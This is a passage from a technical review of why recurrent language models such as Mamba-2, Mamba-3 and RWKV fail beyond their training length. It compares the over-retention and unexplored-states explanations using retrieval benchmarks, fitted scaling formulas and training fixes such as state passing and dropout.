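hₜ = αₜRₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ)ΔₜαₜRₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + λₜΔₜBₜxₜ

First, each step writes a blend of the current token and the previous one, in proportions set by λₜ, which lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the input. Second, the matrix Rₜ rotates pairs of values in the state by angles that also depend on the input. With λₜ = 1 and no rotation, the formula is that of Mamba-2. (A further variant does more computation per step with a state of the same size.)

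Rotation lets the model track things it cannot track with decay alone, such as whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The model can turn its state by 180 degrees at each 1 and leave it unchanged at each 0, so the final direction gives the answer. A retention factor between 0 and 1 can shrink the state but not flip it. Lahoti and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 160 symbols and tested them on strings of 256. Mamba-3 was always right, while Mamba-2 did no better than guessing. Like induction heads, though, this task needs almost no memory.

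In the more informative comparison, Lahoti and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Mamba-2, Mamba-3, Gated DeltaNet and a Transformer on the same 100 billion tokens, in 2K-token sequences. They then tested how well the models predicted new text at increasing lengths. Mamba-3 continued to do well, while Mamba-2 got worse on longer contexts. They also ran RULER's three single-needle tasks at 1K, 2K and 4K tokens. The table below combines their 2K and 4K scores with the RWKV-7 results of Peng and colleagues. The three needle scores are percentages for retrieving, in order, a number in repeated sentences, a number in essays and a 32-digit identifier in essays.

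| Model | Training length | Tested length | Task | Score | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 1.5B | 2K | 2K | Three needles | 99.6 / 53.8 / 87.4 | Recall loss |
| Mamba-2 1.5B | 2K | 4K | Three needles | 62.0 / 11.8 / 13.4 | Possibly collapse |
| Gated DeltaNet 1.5B | 2K | 2K | Three needles | 100 / 93.8 / 68.4 | Recall loss |
| Gated DeltaNet 1.5B | 2K | 4K | Three needles | 99.8 / 49.8 / 34.2 | Recall loss |
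| Mamba-3 1.5B | 2K | 2K | Three needles | 100 / 95.4 / 81.4 | Recall loss |
| Mamba-3 1.5B | 2K | 4K | Three needles | 88.2 / 50.6 / 34.2 | Recall loss |
| RWKV-7 World | 4K | Up to 32K | Prediction on books | Worse after 10K | Mild collapse |
| RWKV-7 World 1.5B | 4K | Beyond 20.6K | Passkey | Perfect to 19.6K | Unclear |
| RWKV-7 World 2.9B | 4K | Beyond 35K | Passkey | Perfect to 35K | Unclear |
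| RWKV-7 World 1.5B, fine-tuned | 128K | About 40K | Passkey | Reliable to 29K | Probably recall loss |
| RWKV-7 World 2.9B, fine-tuned | 128K | About 50K | Passkey | Reliable to 30K | Probably recall loss |

The labels in the last column are a matter of judgment. At 4K, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-3 still find a number among repeated sentences most or all of the time, so they have not collapsed. Mamba-2 does badly even on that task, and its predictions also get worse at longer lengths, which suggests collapse. Past the training length, the recurrent models held up better than the Transformer in the same tests, which scored at least 99 percent on all three tasks at 2K and zero on all three at 4K. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the Transformer's position signal may be the cause.

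Mamba-3 is the clearest case of a new design that reduces collapse, and it also improved on some recall tasks. At 4K, it found a number in essays 51 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for Mamba-2, but its score on that task fell by almost half when the length doubled. At 2K, which is within the training length, Mamba-3 was far better than Mamba-2 at finding a number in essays but slightly worse at finding an identifier.

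Mamba-3 was no better than Mamba-2 at extracting information from loosely structured documents. Lahoti and colleagues tested this on SWDE and FDA, with inputs cut to 2K tokens. Mamba-3 scored 28.5 and 23.4, and Mamba-2 scored 30.7 and 23.7. Gated DeltaNet scored slightly higher, at 32.7 and 28.3, and the Transformer much higher, at 48.9 and 58.4. Reducing collapse did not narrow the gap with the Transformer, even though all four models had seen inputs of this length in training.

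*Gated Delta Networks* (2024), which introduced Gated DeltaNet, used the same three needle tasks to separate the effects of decay and the delta rule. When the surrounding text was repeated sentences, DeltaNet, which has no decay, was almost perfect at every length. Mamba-2 got much worse beyond 2K, which the paper attributes to it discarding old information too quickly. When the surrounding text was essays, the models with decay did better than DeltaNet because they could clear out irrelevant text. Gated DeltaNet also remembered long identifiers better than Mamba-2, which the paper attributes to the delta rule.

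The later results only partly support that last point. In the tests by Lahoti and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet beat Mamba-2 on identifiers at 4K, but Mamba-2 scored higher at 1K (95.8 to 83.8) and 2K (87.4 to 68.4). Gated DeltaNet's advantage at 4K may therefore come more from handling unfamiliar lengths than from storing complicated values. At 2K, Mamba-2 also found the long identifier more often than the short number, even though the identifier contains more to remember. A single needle score at one length is therefore weak evidence about the size of a model's memory.

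### The developers' replies

The teams behind these models take different positions on unlimited context. Lahoti and colleagues accept that a fixed-size state is a natural weakness for retrieval, and predict that layers like theirs will mostly be used alongside attention in hybrid models. Peng and colleagues argue that more training on long sequences can extend the context limit.

Peng and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning both larger World models on sequences of 128K tokens, and report that this can restore the ability to handle long contexts. After fine-tuning, the 1.5B model found the passkey reliably up to 29K tokens, up from 19.6K, and clearly declined only around 40K. The 2.9B model's decline moved to around 50K. But they put its reliable range at 30K, which is no longer than the 35K over which it had been perfect before fine-tuning.

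Training can therefore raise the limit, but here making the training sequences 32 times longer raised it by a much smaller factor. Both models still failed an easy retrieval test at less than half the length of their new training sequences, so unfamiliar length alone can't explain the failure.

Part of the reason may be that those 128K sequences could consist of many unrelated texts. Peng and colleagues packed short documents together into one sequence, and they gave extra weight to documents of more than 32,768 characters, which is only about 8K tokens by their own conversion. When the texts are unrelated, a model gains little from remembering the first while it reads the last. Such training exposes the model to states that have processed 128K tokens, but gives it much less practice at carrying a fact over that distance.

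## Do Mamba models fail because they keep too much?

On long texts, Mamba-2 loses recent material as well as old. Any model with a fixed-size state must lose something, but one would expect the oldest material to go first. In the passkey tests by Chen and colleagues, every official Mamba-2 model except the smallest was nearly perfect up to 8K tokens, which they give as the training length. Past 16K, accuracy was poor or zero at every model size, even when the passkey was recent.

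The same models would probably have found a recent passkey if given only the last 8K tokens of the input. The earlier text must therefore still have been interfering with retrieval. Chen and colleagues (October 2024, most recently revised January 2026) argue that Mamba-2's state is so large relative to its short training sequences that the model never had to learn to forget.

### How old tokens drown out new ones

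Unrolled from a zero state, the Mamba-2 update is a weighted sum of everything the head has read, with Bᵢ as the key and xᵢ as the value:

hₜ = Σᵢ wᵢBᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ = Δᵢ × αᵢ₊₁ × … × αₜ

The weight wᵢ is the strength with which the head wrote token i, reduced by all the decay since then. Now suppose that the head needs the value from token j and that its query matches that token's key exactly. The result has two parts:

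Bⱼᵀhₜ = wⱼ(BⱼᵀBⱼ)xⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢ(BⱼᵀBᵢ)xᵢ

The first part is the value the head should retrieve. The rest is interference from every other value, in proportion to how much its key overlaps with Bⱼ and how much of it remains. Interference stays low only if the keys are nearly perpendicular or the old weights have decayed.

Mamba-2's keys have 128 entries, so some keys must overlap once there are more than 128 keys. Random keys of unit length give a rough estimate of the resulting interference. Two such keys typically overlap by about 1/√128, or 0.09, with either a positive or negative sign. If the head writes every token equally strongly and nothing decays, the contributions of n tokens partly cancel and add up to about √(n/128) times the size of the value being retrieved. Interference is then as large as that value after 128 tokens and eight times as large after 8,192. Trained models do better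 because they can write unimportant tokens weakly and spread their memory over many heads, but their interference also grows if they don't forget.

Being recent doesn't help a token much. A new token hasn't decayed at all, but if older tokens have barely decayed either, they interfere with it as much as with any other token.

Decay limits interference. With α = 0.99 and the same random keys, interference levels off at about 0.6 times the size of a newly written value, however long the text is, but anything written 1,000 tokens back has almost disappeared. If all training sequences end at 8K tokens, a head may do best by keeping everything, since the rest of the network can learn to work despite 8K tokens' worth of interference. On a longer text, the interference in that head keeps growing past the levels the model saw in training.

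Chen and colleagues call this overparameterization of the state. It implies that, for a given training length, a larger state should make collapse more likely, because a model with more room has less need to learn to forget.

### What happens inside the state

To see how much Mamba-2 forgets, Chen and colleagues multiplied together the retention factors in one layer of the 370-million-parameter model. In the heads whose states later blew up, the first token still had over 0.997 of its original weight after 8K tokens. (The first version of the paper gave over 0.8.) If decay continued at the rate implied by 0.997, the first token's weight would halve after about 1.9 million tokens. Even at the rate implied by the older figure, halving would take about 25,000 tokens.

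The size of the state has an upper limit of b/(1 − α), where b is the most that one token can add. With so little forgetting, this limit is far too high to protect the model. A head that keeps 0.997 of a token over 8K steps has an α of about 0.9999996, which makes the limit about 2.7 million times b.

The states of these heads changed sharply once the text exceeded the training length. In one head at 20K tokens, a few channels accounted for most of the variance, while the others stayed fairly stable. A few channels can weaken the rest of a head's output because Mamba-2 normalizes that output, dividing it by its root-mean-square size. If 64 numbers all have size 1 and one of them grows to 80, normalization shrinks the other 63 to about a tenth of their previous size, so they have little effect on later layers. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also traced the change to specific heads. In the 130-million-parameter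 Mamba-2, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between 2,048 and 8,192 tokens, while most heads behaved normally.

Other observations fit the interference formula less well. The formula treats the keys and write strengths as given, but Chen and colleagues found that Bₜ and Δₜ changed sharply in the collapsing heads, with Bₜ exploding first, while the values xₜ stayed relatively stable. The models also collapsed on a prompt of only newline characters, which contains almost nothing to remember. Because every token in this prompt is the same, after the first few hundred tokens the keys in a higher layer can only change if the layers below change their output. This suggests that drifting states in lower layers distort what higher layers write.

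A chain reaction would also help explain why the failure is so abrupt. With random keys, interference at 16K tokens is only 1.4 times as large as at 8K, which seems too small an increase to turn near-perfect retrieval into almost none. "Too full" is therefore best understood as a build-up of numbers that the network can't handle, rather than a lack of room for facts in the state.

### Longer training and forced forgetting

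If the model learns not to forget, the problem should emerge as training proceeds. Chen and colleagues trained a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 from scratch on sequences of 512 tokens and tested checkpoints. Only the later checkpoints collapsed on longer inputs, and they were better than the earlier ones at retrieving passkeys from short inputs. More training thus improved memory at lengths seen in training but worsened it beyond them, which is a typical sign of overfitting.

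Buitrago Ruiz and Gu later found the same pattern in a Mamba-2 model with 85 million parameters and a training length of 1,024 tokens. It started to fail on longer text only after more than about 13 billion tokens of training, 7.5 times the amount the Chinchilla scaling laws recommend for its size. They also found that larger models needed longer training sequences to avoid collapse. Larger models have larger states, so this is consistent with the over-retention account, but the experiment can't separate the effects of model size and state size because the two increased together.

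A more direct test is to make a trained model forget. Chen and colleagues tried three ways of doing so without any retraining:

- They scaled down the retention factor and the strength of writing, so that the model forgot more and stored less.
- They put a cap on the size of the state and shrank it whenever it exceeded the cap.
- They simulated a sliding window by subtracting an old state from the current one.

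The last method relies on the state being a weighted sum. To get a state that contains only the last r tokens, the head takes the state from r steps ago, applies the decay that has happened since, and subtracts the result:

hₜ(last r tokens) = hₜ − (αₜ₋ᵣ₊₁ × … × αₜ) hₜ₋ᵣ

This removes everything the head wrote before the window and leaves the rest untouched. The model has to update two states in parallel, which doubles the memory and computation needed to generate text.

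With any of the three methods, the 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 could process long documents past 64K tokens without collapsing. Capping the state gave much worse predictions on shorter text, perhaps because it changed the relative sizes of the heads. Chen and colleagues also tried an existing fix that reduces the step size Δ. This more than tripled the usable length for prediction, but the model still collapsed eventually and did worse on passkeys at every length. A smaller Δ makes a head write less but also retain more, so if over-retention is the problem, only the reduced writing helps.

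The sliding window is the best evidence that old content causes the damage, because subtracting that content prevents the damage. But it doesn't show why old content is harmful. A state that holds only the last few thousand tokens also resembles the states that occur in training, so the window would work equally well if the real problem were unfamiliar states, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose. The window prevents collapse but doesn't improve recall, because facts from before the window are lost.

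### Two fitted laws

If short training sequences prevent a model from learning to forget, long enough ones should teach it. Chen and colleagues looked for the length at which this happens in Mamba-2 models of different sizes. They trained three small models from scratch and continued the training of three official ones, with sequences of up to 256K tokens. Then they gave each model a million newline characters. They counted it as collapsed if its perplexity rose above twice the highest value within its training length. The shortest training length without collapse fits a straight line:

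L(forget) = 5.172N − 4.469

N is the number of values in the whole model's state, in millions, and L is in thousands of tokens. They also measured each model's effective context length on the passkey test, at their threshold of 95 percent, and this fits an exponential curve:

L(passkey) = 4.756(1.365ᴺ − 1) − 0.742

The 370-million-parameter model has 48 layers with a width of 1,024, so N = 256 × 1,024 × 48 = 12.58 million. The first formula gives 5.172 × 12.58 − 4.469, or about 61K tokens. The second gives 4.756 × (1.365^12.58 − 1) − 0.742, or about 233K tokens. The table applies both formulas to all six models, so its values are calculated rather than measured.

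| Mamba-2 model | State, millions of values | Training length needed to learn forgetting | Longest passkey context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36M | 0.79 | Below zero | 0.6K |
| 47M | 1.57 | 3.7K | 2.3K |
| 85M | 2.36 | 7.7K | 4.4K |
| 130M | 4.72 | 20K | 15K |
| 370M | 12.58 | 61K | 233K |
| 780M | 18.87 | 93K | 1.7M |

By this estimate, the official models were trained on sequences that were much too short. The 370M model would have needed sequences more than seven times as long if its training sequences were 8K tokens long, as Chen and colleagues report, or about 30 times as long if they were 2,048 tokens, as Buitrago Ruiz and Gu report.

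The formulas are more precise than the evidence supports. They are based on five models at most, because Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to finish the runs with the largest one. The researchers confirmed only that this 780M model still collapsed at training lengths below 128K, so the straight line's prediction of 93K may be too low. Of the other five models, only the 370M model has a state of more than 5 million values, and it largely determines both the slope of the line and the bend of the exponential curve. The exponential formula has three fitted constants, which leaves little data to check it against. For small states, the straight line predicts a negative length, which is impossible.

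The passkey formula is also very sensitive to N. Chen and colleagues list 12.9 million values for the 370M model's state, which changes the two results to 62K and 258K. A 2.5 percent difference in state size changes the passkey length by 11 percent. The curve would predict a passkey context of 12 million tokens for the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2, which has about 25 million state values, but nothing in the data supports extrapolating that far.

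The repetitive filler also inflates the passkey results. Each repetition writes much the same values under much the same keys, so interference builds up in only a few directions and the passkey remains easy to separate from it. Chen and colleagues expected exponential growth because the information in repetitive filler hardly increases with length, while the number of distinct states a model can represent grows exponentially with the number of values in its state. They also chose the saved version of each model with the best passkey score, and they note that versions with very similar prediction losses could differ a lot on this test.

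Still, their best 370M model retrieved passkeys almost perfectly at 256K tokens, although it was trained only to predict ordinary text, with no passkey examples. A recurrent model can therefore learn to avoid collapse and still retain one fact over a very long context. This result doesn't show how much distinct information fits in the state. Recall can also fail when the state has room. Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) found in *Beyond State Capacity* that Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters often fail to write the relevant tokens strongly enough, even when told in advance what to look for.

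The training data may have made forgetting easier to learn. Chen and colleagues removed every document shorter than 4K tokens, about 97.6 percent of the original data, and joined the rest into longer sequences. Many of the longest sequences must have contained several unrelated documents, as in RWKV-7's 128K training. Such sequences help a model learn to discard old material when it stops being useful.

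### RWKV-6 and the original Mamba

RWKV-6 collapses too, as Mamba-2 does. When Chen and colleagues gave the newline prompt to RWKV-6 models with 1.6 and 3 billion parameters, the models' predictions became much worse well past the training length, until they were close to random guessing. On passkeys, however, RWKV-5 and RWKV-6 degraded less severely than the Mamba models. Chen and colleagues suggest that this may be because the RWKV models have smaller states and a different architecture.

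State size alone can't explain the difference. The original Mamba's state is only an eighth the size of Mamba-2's, yet it also clearly collapsed on the same passkey test. A very small RWKV-6 model can also fail if its training sequences are short enough. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a 70-million-parameter version on 35 billion tokens in sequences of just 256 tokens, and its predictions got worse on longer text. Peng and colleagues suspected similar overfitting in RWKV-7.

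### Later tests of the account

The claim about state size has been the hardest to confirm. In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) trained small Mamba models to rebuild drawings of handwritten characters from randomly placed patches. The models did best with about twice as many patches as the training maximum. At about four times the maximum, their reconstructions became worse than predicting the average patch. Changing the state size had no visible effect on the number of patches at which this happened, and Rathjens and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the result of Chen and colleagues.

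Rathjens and colleagues also found that the model trained on shorter sequences forgot sooner, the opposite of what we would expect if short training taught models to keep everything. They showed two models 16,384 patches of one image and then the same number from another. After 8,192 patches of the second image, the model trained on sequences of up to 1,024 patches had lost all trace of the first image, while the one trained on up to 4,096 still showed remnants of it.

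These models used the original Mamba design, were only 16 numbers wide, and processed patches whose order carried no meaning, so the result may not transfer to language models with millions of state values. One finding even supports the idea that accumulated content harms performance. When Rathjens and colleagues lengthened the part of the input that contained only requests for patches, performance held up to about 16 times the training length, compared with four times when they lengthened the part that supplied new patches. They suggest that requests are easier to process because they add no new information to the state.

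*LongMamba* (2025) gives nearly the opposite diagnosis for the original Mamba, which is that past the training length, memory decays too much to preserve information from the whole text. Both diagnoses can hold, even within one model, because different parts of the state decay at different rates. Some parts may keep so much that they disrupt the output, while others lose facts that the model needs.

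Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that at 8,192 tokens, the predictions of the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 still depended heavily on the first tokens of the text, as one would expect from a model that doesn't forget. But state size and training length don't alone determine whether a model collapses. In their experiments, a 45-million-parameter Mamba-2 did worse beyond its training length when the only change was a slower increase in the learning rate at the start of training.

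They also stopped official Mamba-2 models from collapsing at lengths up to 32K, with only 100 further training steps on 2K-token sequences. Most of these sequences started from the state left by another text instead of from zero. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 370M model needs sequences of 61K tokens to learn to forget, especially since Chen and colleagues also passed states from one sequence to the next in their runs. The tests may explain part of the difference, because a model can predict 32K tokens of ordinary text well and still fail on a million newlines. The 61K figure is therefore best treated as specific to one training recipe and one very demanding test. After the extra training, the 130M model's state was larger than before at almost every position, yet the model no longer collapsed, so a large state isn't harmful in itself.

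## Do they fail because training shows them too few states?

If a large state is harmless in itself, something else must make models fail on long inputs. In July 2025, Buitrago Ruiz and Gu proposed the unexplored states hypothesis, which says that long inputs produce states that did not arise in training. On this account, training sequences start from a zero state and are short, so the model learns to use only the states that arise early in a text.

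### States that training never produces

A recurrent model's output depends only on the current token and the state:

yₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ)

Ordinary text has much the same mix of tokens at position 10,000 as at position 1,000, so new kinds of tokens can't explain the failure. But the model's state can change between those positions. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call a state attainable if the model would reach it by reading indefinitely. Training covers only the attainable states that arise in the first few thousand positions. Given enough training, the model fits those states closely and may give poor results on any others.

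This would explain why longer training runs make the failure worse, since the model has more time to overfit. It also fits the observation that the spread of state values in the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2 almost doubled past the training length.

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu offer a similar explanation for the influence of the earliest tokens. In official Mamba-2 models, removing the first half of an 8,192-token text changed the next prediction almost completely, with an Effective Remembrance close to 1. They suspect that a model whose state always starts at zero uses the first few tokens to move it quickly away from zero, and so comes to depend on those tokens too much.

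Wang (2024), in *LongSSM*, had already blamed the zero starting state, using a mathematical argument about a simplified model with one linear layer. The correct output is a weighted sum of past inputs, and ρ(s) is the weight of the input from s steps ago. The model approximates these weights with a sum of decaying exponentials:

ρ̂(s) = Σₖ cₖ exp(−λₖs)

Substituting u = exp(−s) turns each exponential into a power of u, so the model is in effect fitting a polynomial Σₖ cₖu^λₖ. Training on sequences of length T fits this polynomial only between u = exp(−T) and u = 1. Longer inputs also use values of u closer to zero, where the polynomial can be far off even if it fits well in the training range. Mamba's decay depends on its input, so for Mamba this is only an analogy.

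*Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) studies linear recurrent models that have enough memory to store their whole context. It shows that, if the training data are varied enough, all models with the lowest possible training loss respond identically to inputs within the training length. They can still differ on longer inputs, and the learning rate influences which of them training produces. A model can therefore fail on long inputs even when it has enough memory.

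Wang's remedy was to feed the model consecutive pieces of text and start each piece from the state left by the one before. A 30-million-parameter Mamba trained this way on pieces of just 32 tokens kept predicting well up to 32,768 tokens. When each piece started from a zero state instead, the same model had trouble beyond 1,024 tokens. However, the model trained with Wang's method did worse when the test text was shuffled, because the state then carried irrelevant information, and training became unstable for a 140-million-parameter S5, an older type of model.

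### Four ways to start a sequence

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu used the starting state to test their hypothesis. If a sequence starts from a state h₀ instead of zero, and the layer's inputs stay the same, the recurrence gives

hₜ = (the state the text would produce from zero) + AₜAₜ₋₁…A₁h₀

In a head that forgets very little, h₀ stays almost intact through the whole training sequence. The model then has to predict well while its state holds content that didn't come from the current text, much as it would late in a long document.

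They took official Mamba-2 models and trained them for 100 more steps, about 0.02 percent of the original training, on sequences of 2,048 tokens. They tried four kinds of starting state, each closer than the last to what the model would meet in use:

- **Random noise.** Every value in the state comes from the same bell curve with a mean of zero.
- **Fitted noise.** Each head has its own bell curve, whose mean and spread match the final states of recent training sequences. The values are still independent of one another.
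- **State passing.** The sequence starts from the final state of an unrelated sequence in the previous batch. In a random 10 percent of cases it starts from zero, so that the model still works on text with no earlier context.
- **Truncated backpropagation through time.** The sequence starts from the final state of the preceding part of the same document, as in Wang's method.

They then measured how well each model predicted text up to 32K tokens:

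| Starting state | 370M | 780M | 1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slightly better | Still fails | Still fails |
| Fitted noise | Much better | Much better | Still fails |
| State passing | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |
| Truncated backpropagation | Repaired | Repaired | Repaired |

Random noise of the right strength did repair a smaller model of about 125 million parameters. Too little noise had no effect, and too much worsened the model's predictions.

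More realistic starting states could repair larger models. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu infer that the values in a larger model's state depend on one another in complicated ways, which independent random draws can't reproduce.

The pattern also helps rule out the simpler explanation that these models only need practice at discarding useless content. Noise contains nothing useful, so starting from it should train a model to discard it. If that were enough, random noise should have helped the larger models more than it did. State passing and truncated backpropagation worked about equally well, which suggests that the starting state doesn't need to come from the same document.

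With 500 steps of half a million tokens each (250 million tokens, or about 0.1 percent of the original training), state passing gave stable predictions up to 128K tokens. It also worked on the original Mamba (after 1,000 steps), on a 70-million-parameter RWKV-6, and on Gated Linear Attention (GLA), which adds input-dependent decay to linear attention.

These models train on 2K-token sequences, but each sequence inherits a state that may have already passed through many earlier ones. With a 10 percent chance of a reset each time, the average starting state has gone through nine sequences, or about 18,000 tokens. Once the process has run long enough, about 18 percent of starting states have gone through at least 32K tokens, and about one in 850 has gone through at least 128K. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that the models learned to handle 128K tokens from 2K-token sequences, because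 they do train on states from very long inputs, although those inputs are chains of unrelated texts. The method saves computation by not computing training corrections across the whole length.

### Can the repaired models use distant text?

Stable prediction alone doesn't show that a model uses distant text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu call stable performance "length robustness" and reserve "length generalization" for tasks that depend on tokens further apart than the training length. This usage is stricter than their formal definition, which uses only perplexity. They tested three tasks with these longer dependencies.

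On the first ten tasks of BABILong, a 780-million-parameter Mamba-2 did better after state passing, both with a few examples in the prompt and after fine-tuning. Its performance was still reasonable at 256K tokens. Fine-tuning started from the usual zero state, so the benefit of the earlier state passing lasted through further training.

For passkey retrieval, models were fine-tuned for 1,000 steps on 2,048-token examples of the task. The initial states were fitted noise, because a final state from just after the model has given its answer would be an odd place to start the next example. Models fine-tuned with the noise solved the task at lengths at least twice as long as models fine-tuned without it could, and the 780-million-parameter model had perfect accuracy at 256K tokens.

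That is more than 100 times the training length, but the task is especially easy for a model that has trained on it. Chen and colleagues note that such a model could in theory handle unlimited lengths, because it can learn to ignore the filler. The result shows that the model can retain one fact in a familiar format for 256K tokens, but it provides little evidence of how the model would handle facts it hasn't learned to recognize.

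Copying is harder because the model has to store the whole sequence. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained a 45-million-parameter Mamba-2 from scratch on random sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it on sequences of 300 tokens. State passing during training raised the share of correct characters from 0.27 to 0.47, which is still less than half, even though the sequences were far shorter than those in the other tests.

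In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026) repeated the copying test with a model of the same size and no state passing. Their ordinary model got 43 percent of characters right, and other changes to the training raised this to 58 percent. The ordinary models in the two papers differ by 16 points, almost as much as the 20-point gain from state passing, so it is hard to tell how much of that gain would remain under a different training recipe.

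### Unfamiliar states or too much old content?

The over-retention account of Chen and colleagues and the unexplored states hypothesis share many predictions. Both predict that models will fail when training sequences are short, fail more after long training runs, and improve with longer training sequences. Both can also explain why the earliest tokens have too much influence. Chen and colleagues themselves describe the failure as a kind of overfitting, in which short contexts produce states that are "not varied enough" for the model to handle longer contexts.

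The accounts differ on why the models fail. If the cause is over-retention, old content interferes with new content, and the model must learn to forget. If the cause is unfamiliarity, any state can be harmless once the model has trained on it.

The best evidence that unfamiliar states cause the failure comes from the 130-million-parameter Mamba-2. It stopped collapsing after state passing even though its state was larger, so size alone can't explain the collapse. Some individual heads also had a wider spread of values than before. The main difference was that the spread stayed about the same after position 2,048 instead of continuing to grow.

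Schnurr, Sarnthein and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with small models that read a table row by row and predict missing labels. The models were trained on tables of at most 1,000 rows, and the recurrent ones got worse at about 2,000 to 4,000 rows. They also trained a linear-attention version that rescaled its state to a constant size, and it still got worse. In the version without rescaling, the state's direction (the proportions among its values) kept moving away from what it had been at 1,000 rows, especially in the deeper layers.

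But the size of a state doesn't show how much old content it holds. A state can be large because the model writes new tokens strongly, even if it forgets old ones quickly. After state passing, distant tokens had much less influence on the Mamba models' predictions, as we would also expect if the models had learned to forget. Training a model with a state inherited from an unrelated text encourages forgetting. Comparing the retention factors before and after state passing would help distinguish the two explanations.

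*Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) provides newer evidence that over-retention is itself harmful. In its experiments, models with Kimi Delta Attention got worse beyond their training length of 8K tokens because about 1 percent of their channels retained content for far longer than 8K tokens. In one of two settings, limiting how long those channels could retain content was enough to fix the problem, even when the limit was added only after training.

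A similar cap helped the published Kimi Linear model, which had already trained on long contexts. Limiting each channel's memory to about 4,000 tokens lowered the model's perplexity at 16K from 9.50 to 9.24. Training should already have exposed the model to states like those at 16K, so unfamiliar states are a poor explanation for the improvement. The effect is small, though, and the test used web pages. A 16K input may have joined several unrelated pages, in which case forgetting the earlier ones would help.

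The two accounts are compatible. Over-retention is one way for unfamiliar states to arise, because heads that hardly forget keep accumulating content and the state can drift away from what the model saw in training. These states do so much damage because the model lacks practice with them. They can also arise in other ways, as the drift in Schnurr and colleagues' size-controlled models suggests.

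### Is length generalization "readily achievable"?

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that length generalization "is expected to be readily achievable" in recurrent models through simple changes to training. They also advise researchers comparing architectures to focus on performance within the training length, because differences beyond it may be easy to remove.

Their evidence on stable text prediction is good. It covers four architectures, and later work rules out extra training alone as the cause. Vasylenko and colleagues trained the 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba-2 for another 500 million tokens, twice as many as in the 500-step runs, starting each sequence from the usual zero state. Its performance on long inputs hardly changed.

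In the same experiments, Vasylenko and colleagues found that dropout, like state passing, can help. Dropout is a standard method that sets a random share of the numbers inside a network to zero during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. They applied it just before each layer's first matrix multiplication, and in one variant adjusted the remaining numbers to keep the same mean and spread. The table gives percentage scores on RULER as a whole and on its easiest needle task, which is to find a number hidden among repeated sentences.

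| Mamba-2 1.3B | Needle, 8K | Needle, 16K | Needle, 32K | RULER, 2K | RULER, 8K | RULER, 16K | RULER, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 0 | 0 | 38.3 | 8.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| More training, no dropout | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.2 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 |
| More training, adjusted dropout | 100 | 100 | 45 | 50.9 | 18.5 | 13.3 | 5.8 |

Dropout prevented collapse at 16K without changing the starting state. It may work for a related reason, since it also trains the network on a wider range of internal values than ordinary training produces. But recall remained poor. The overall score at 16K was 13.3, even though the model was perfect on the needle task. If that score is an average over RULER's usual 13 tasks, the other 12 averaged about 6 percent.

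Transformers can also overfit to the training length. Vasylenko and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter Transformers on 2K-token sequences and found that performance on longer inputs first improved and then got worse as training went on. Weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights throughout training, made this happen sooner. A Transformer has no recurrent state to leave unexplored, so the hypothesis may describe one case of a more general problem.

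State passing has also had mixed results outside text. When Schnurr and colleagues tried it on their table-reading models, GLA degraded less on long tables, but DeltaNet got worse overall. Unlike in text, every row in a table is equally useful, however long ago the model read it. Starting from the state of an unrelated table may therefore teach the model to discard earlier rows that it still needs.

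Changing the update rule helped DeltaNet. Schnurr and colleagues found that it had learned writing strengths that suited tables of up to 1,000 rows but were too high for longer ones, so late rows overwrote too much. They multiplied the writing strength at position t by 256/(t + 256), which is about 0.2 at position 1,000 and 0.002 at 128,000. DeltaNet then kept improving beyond its training length and got only slightly worse on very long tables, which more varied starting states had not taught it to do.

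Researchers have generally not followed the advice to stop comparing architectures beyond the training length. In March 2026, Lahoti and colleagues still presented strong length extrapolation as an advantage of Mamba-3 over Mamba-2. Vasylenko and colleagues note that developers usually extend a model's context by training it further on longer sequences instead of relying on extrapolation.

Training on longer sequences can also teach a model to store facts it will need much later, which state passing can't. Training sends an error signal backward from each prediction to the earlier computations that contributed to it. State passing and truncated backpropagation carry the state forward from one sequence to the next, but they stop the error signal at the boundary. If the model fails to answer a question because it stored a fact badly in an earlier sequence, the error signal never reaches the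 computations that stored it.

Jiang (2026), in *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, tested how limiting the distance the error signal travels back during training affects multi-query associative recall. A small Gated DeltaNet trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens reached 96.3 percent accuracy when the signal traveled back through the whole sequence. When Jiang stopped the signal every 128 tokens but still carried the state forward, accuracy was 0.6 percent, close to guessing. But long-distance signals contributed very little to training on a task that applied the same fixed rule at every step, because the model could learn the rule from nearby errors.

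The repaired Mamba-2 models could find distant passkeys because they had already learned to store facts within 2,048 tokens and only had to keep them for longer. Even a model that learns recall with the full error signal loses accuracy with distance. Jiang's Gated DeltaNet was right only 26 percent of the time at 128K tokens, although it had no more pairs to remember than at 1K. Strengthening the error signal wherever it faded during backpropagation raised accuracy to 42 percent.

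## Do these models also forget too soon, and can that be adjusted after training?

Even in a model that doesn't collapse, a fact from early in the text can fade until the model can no longer read it. If every token leaves a fraction α of the old state, a memory loses half its strength after

ln 2 / (−ln α) ≈ 0.693 / (1 − α) tokens

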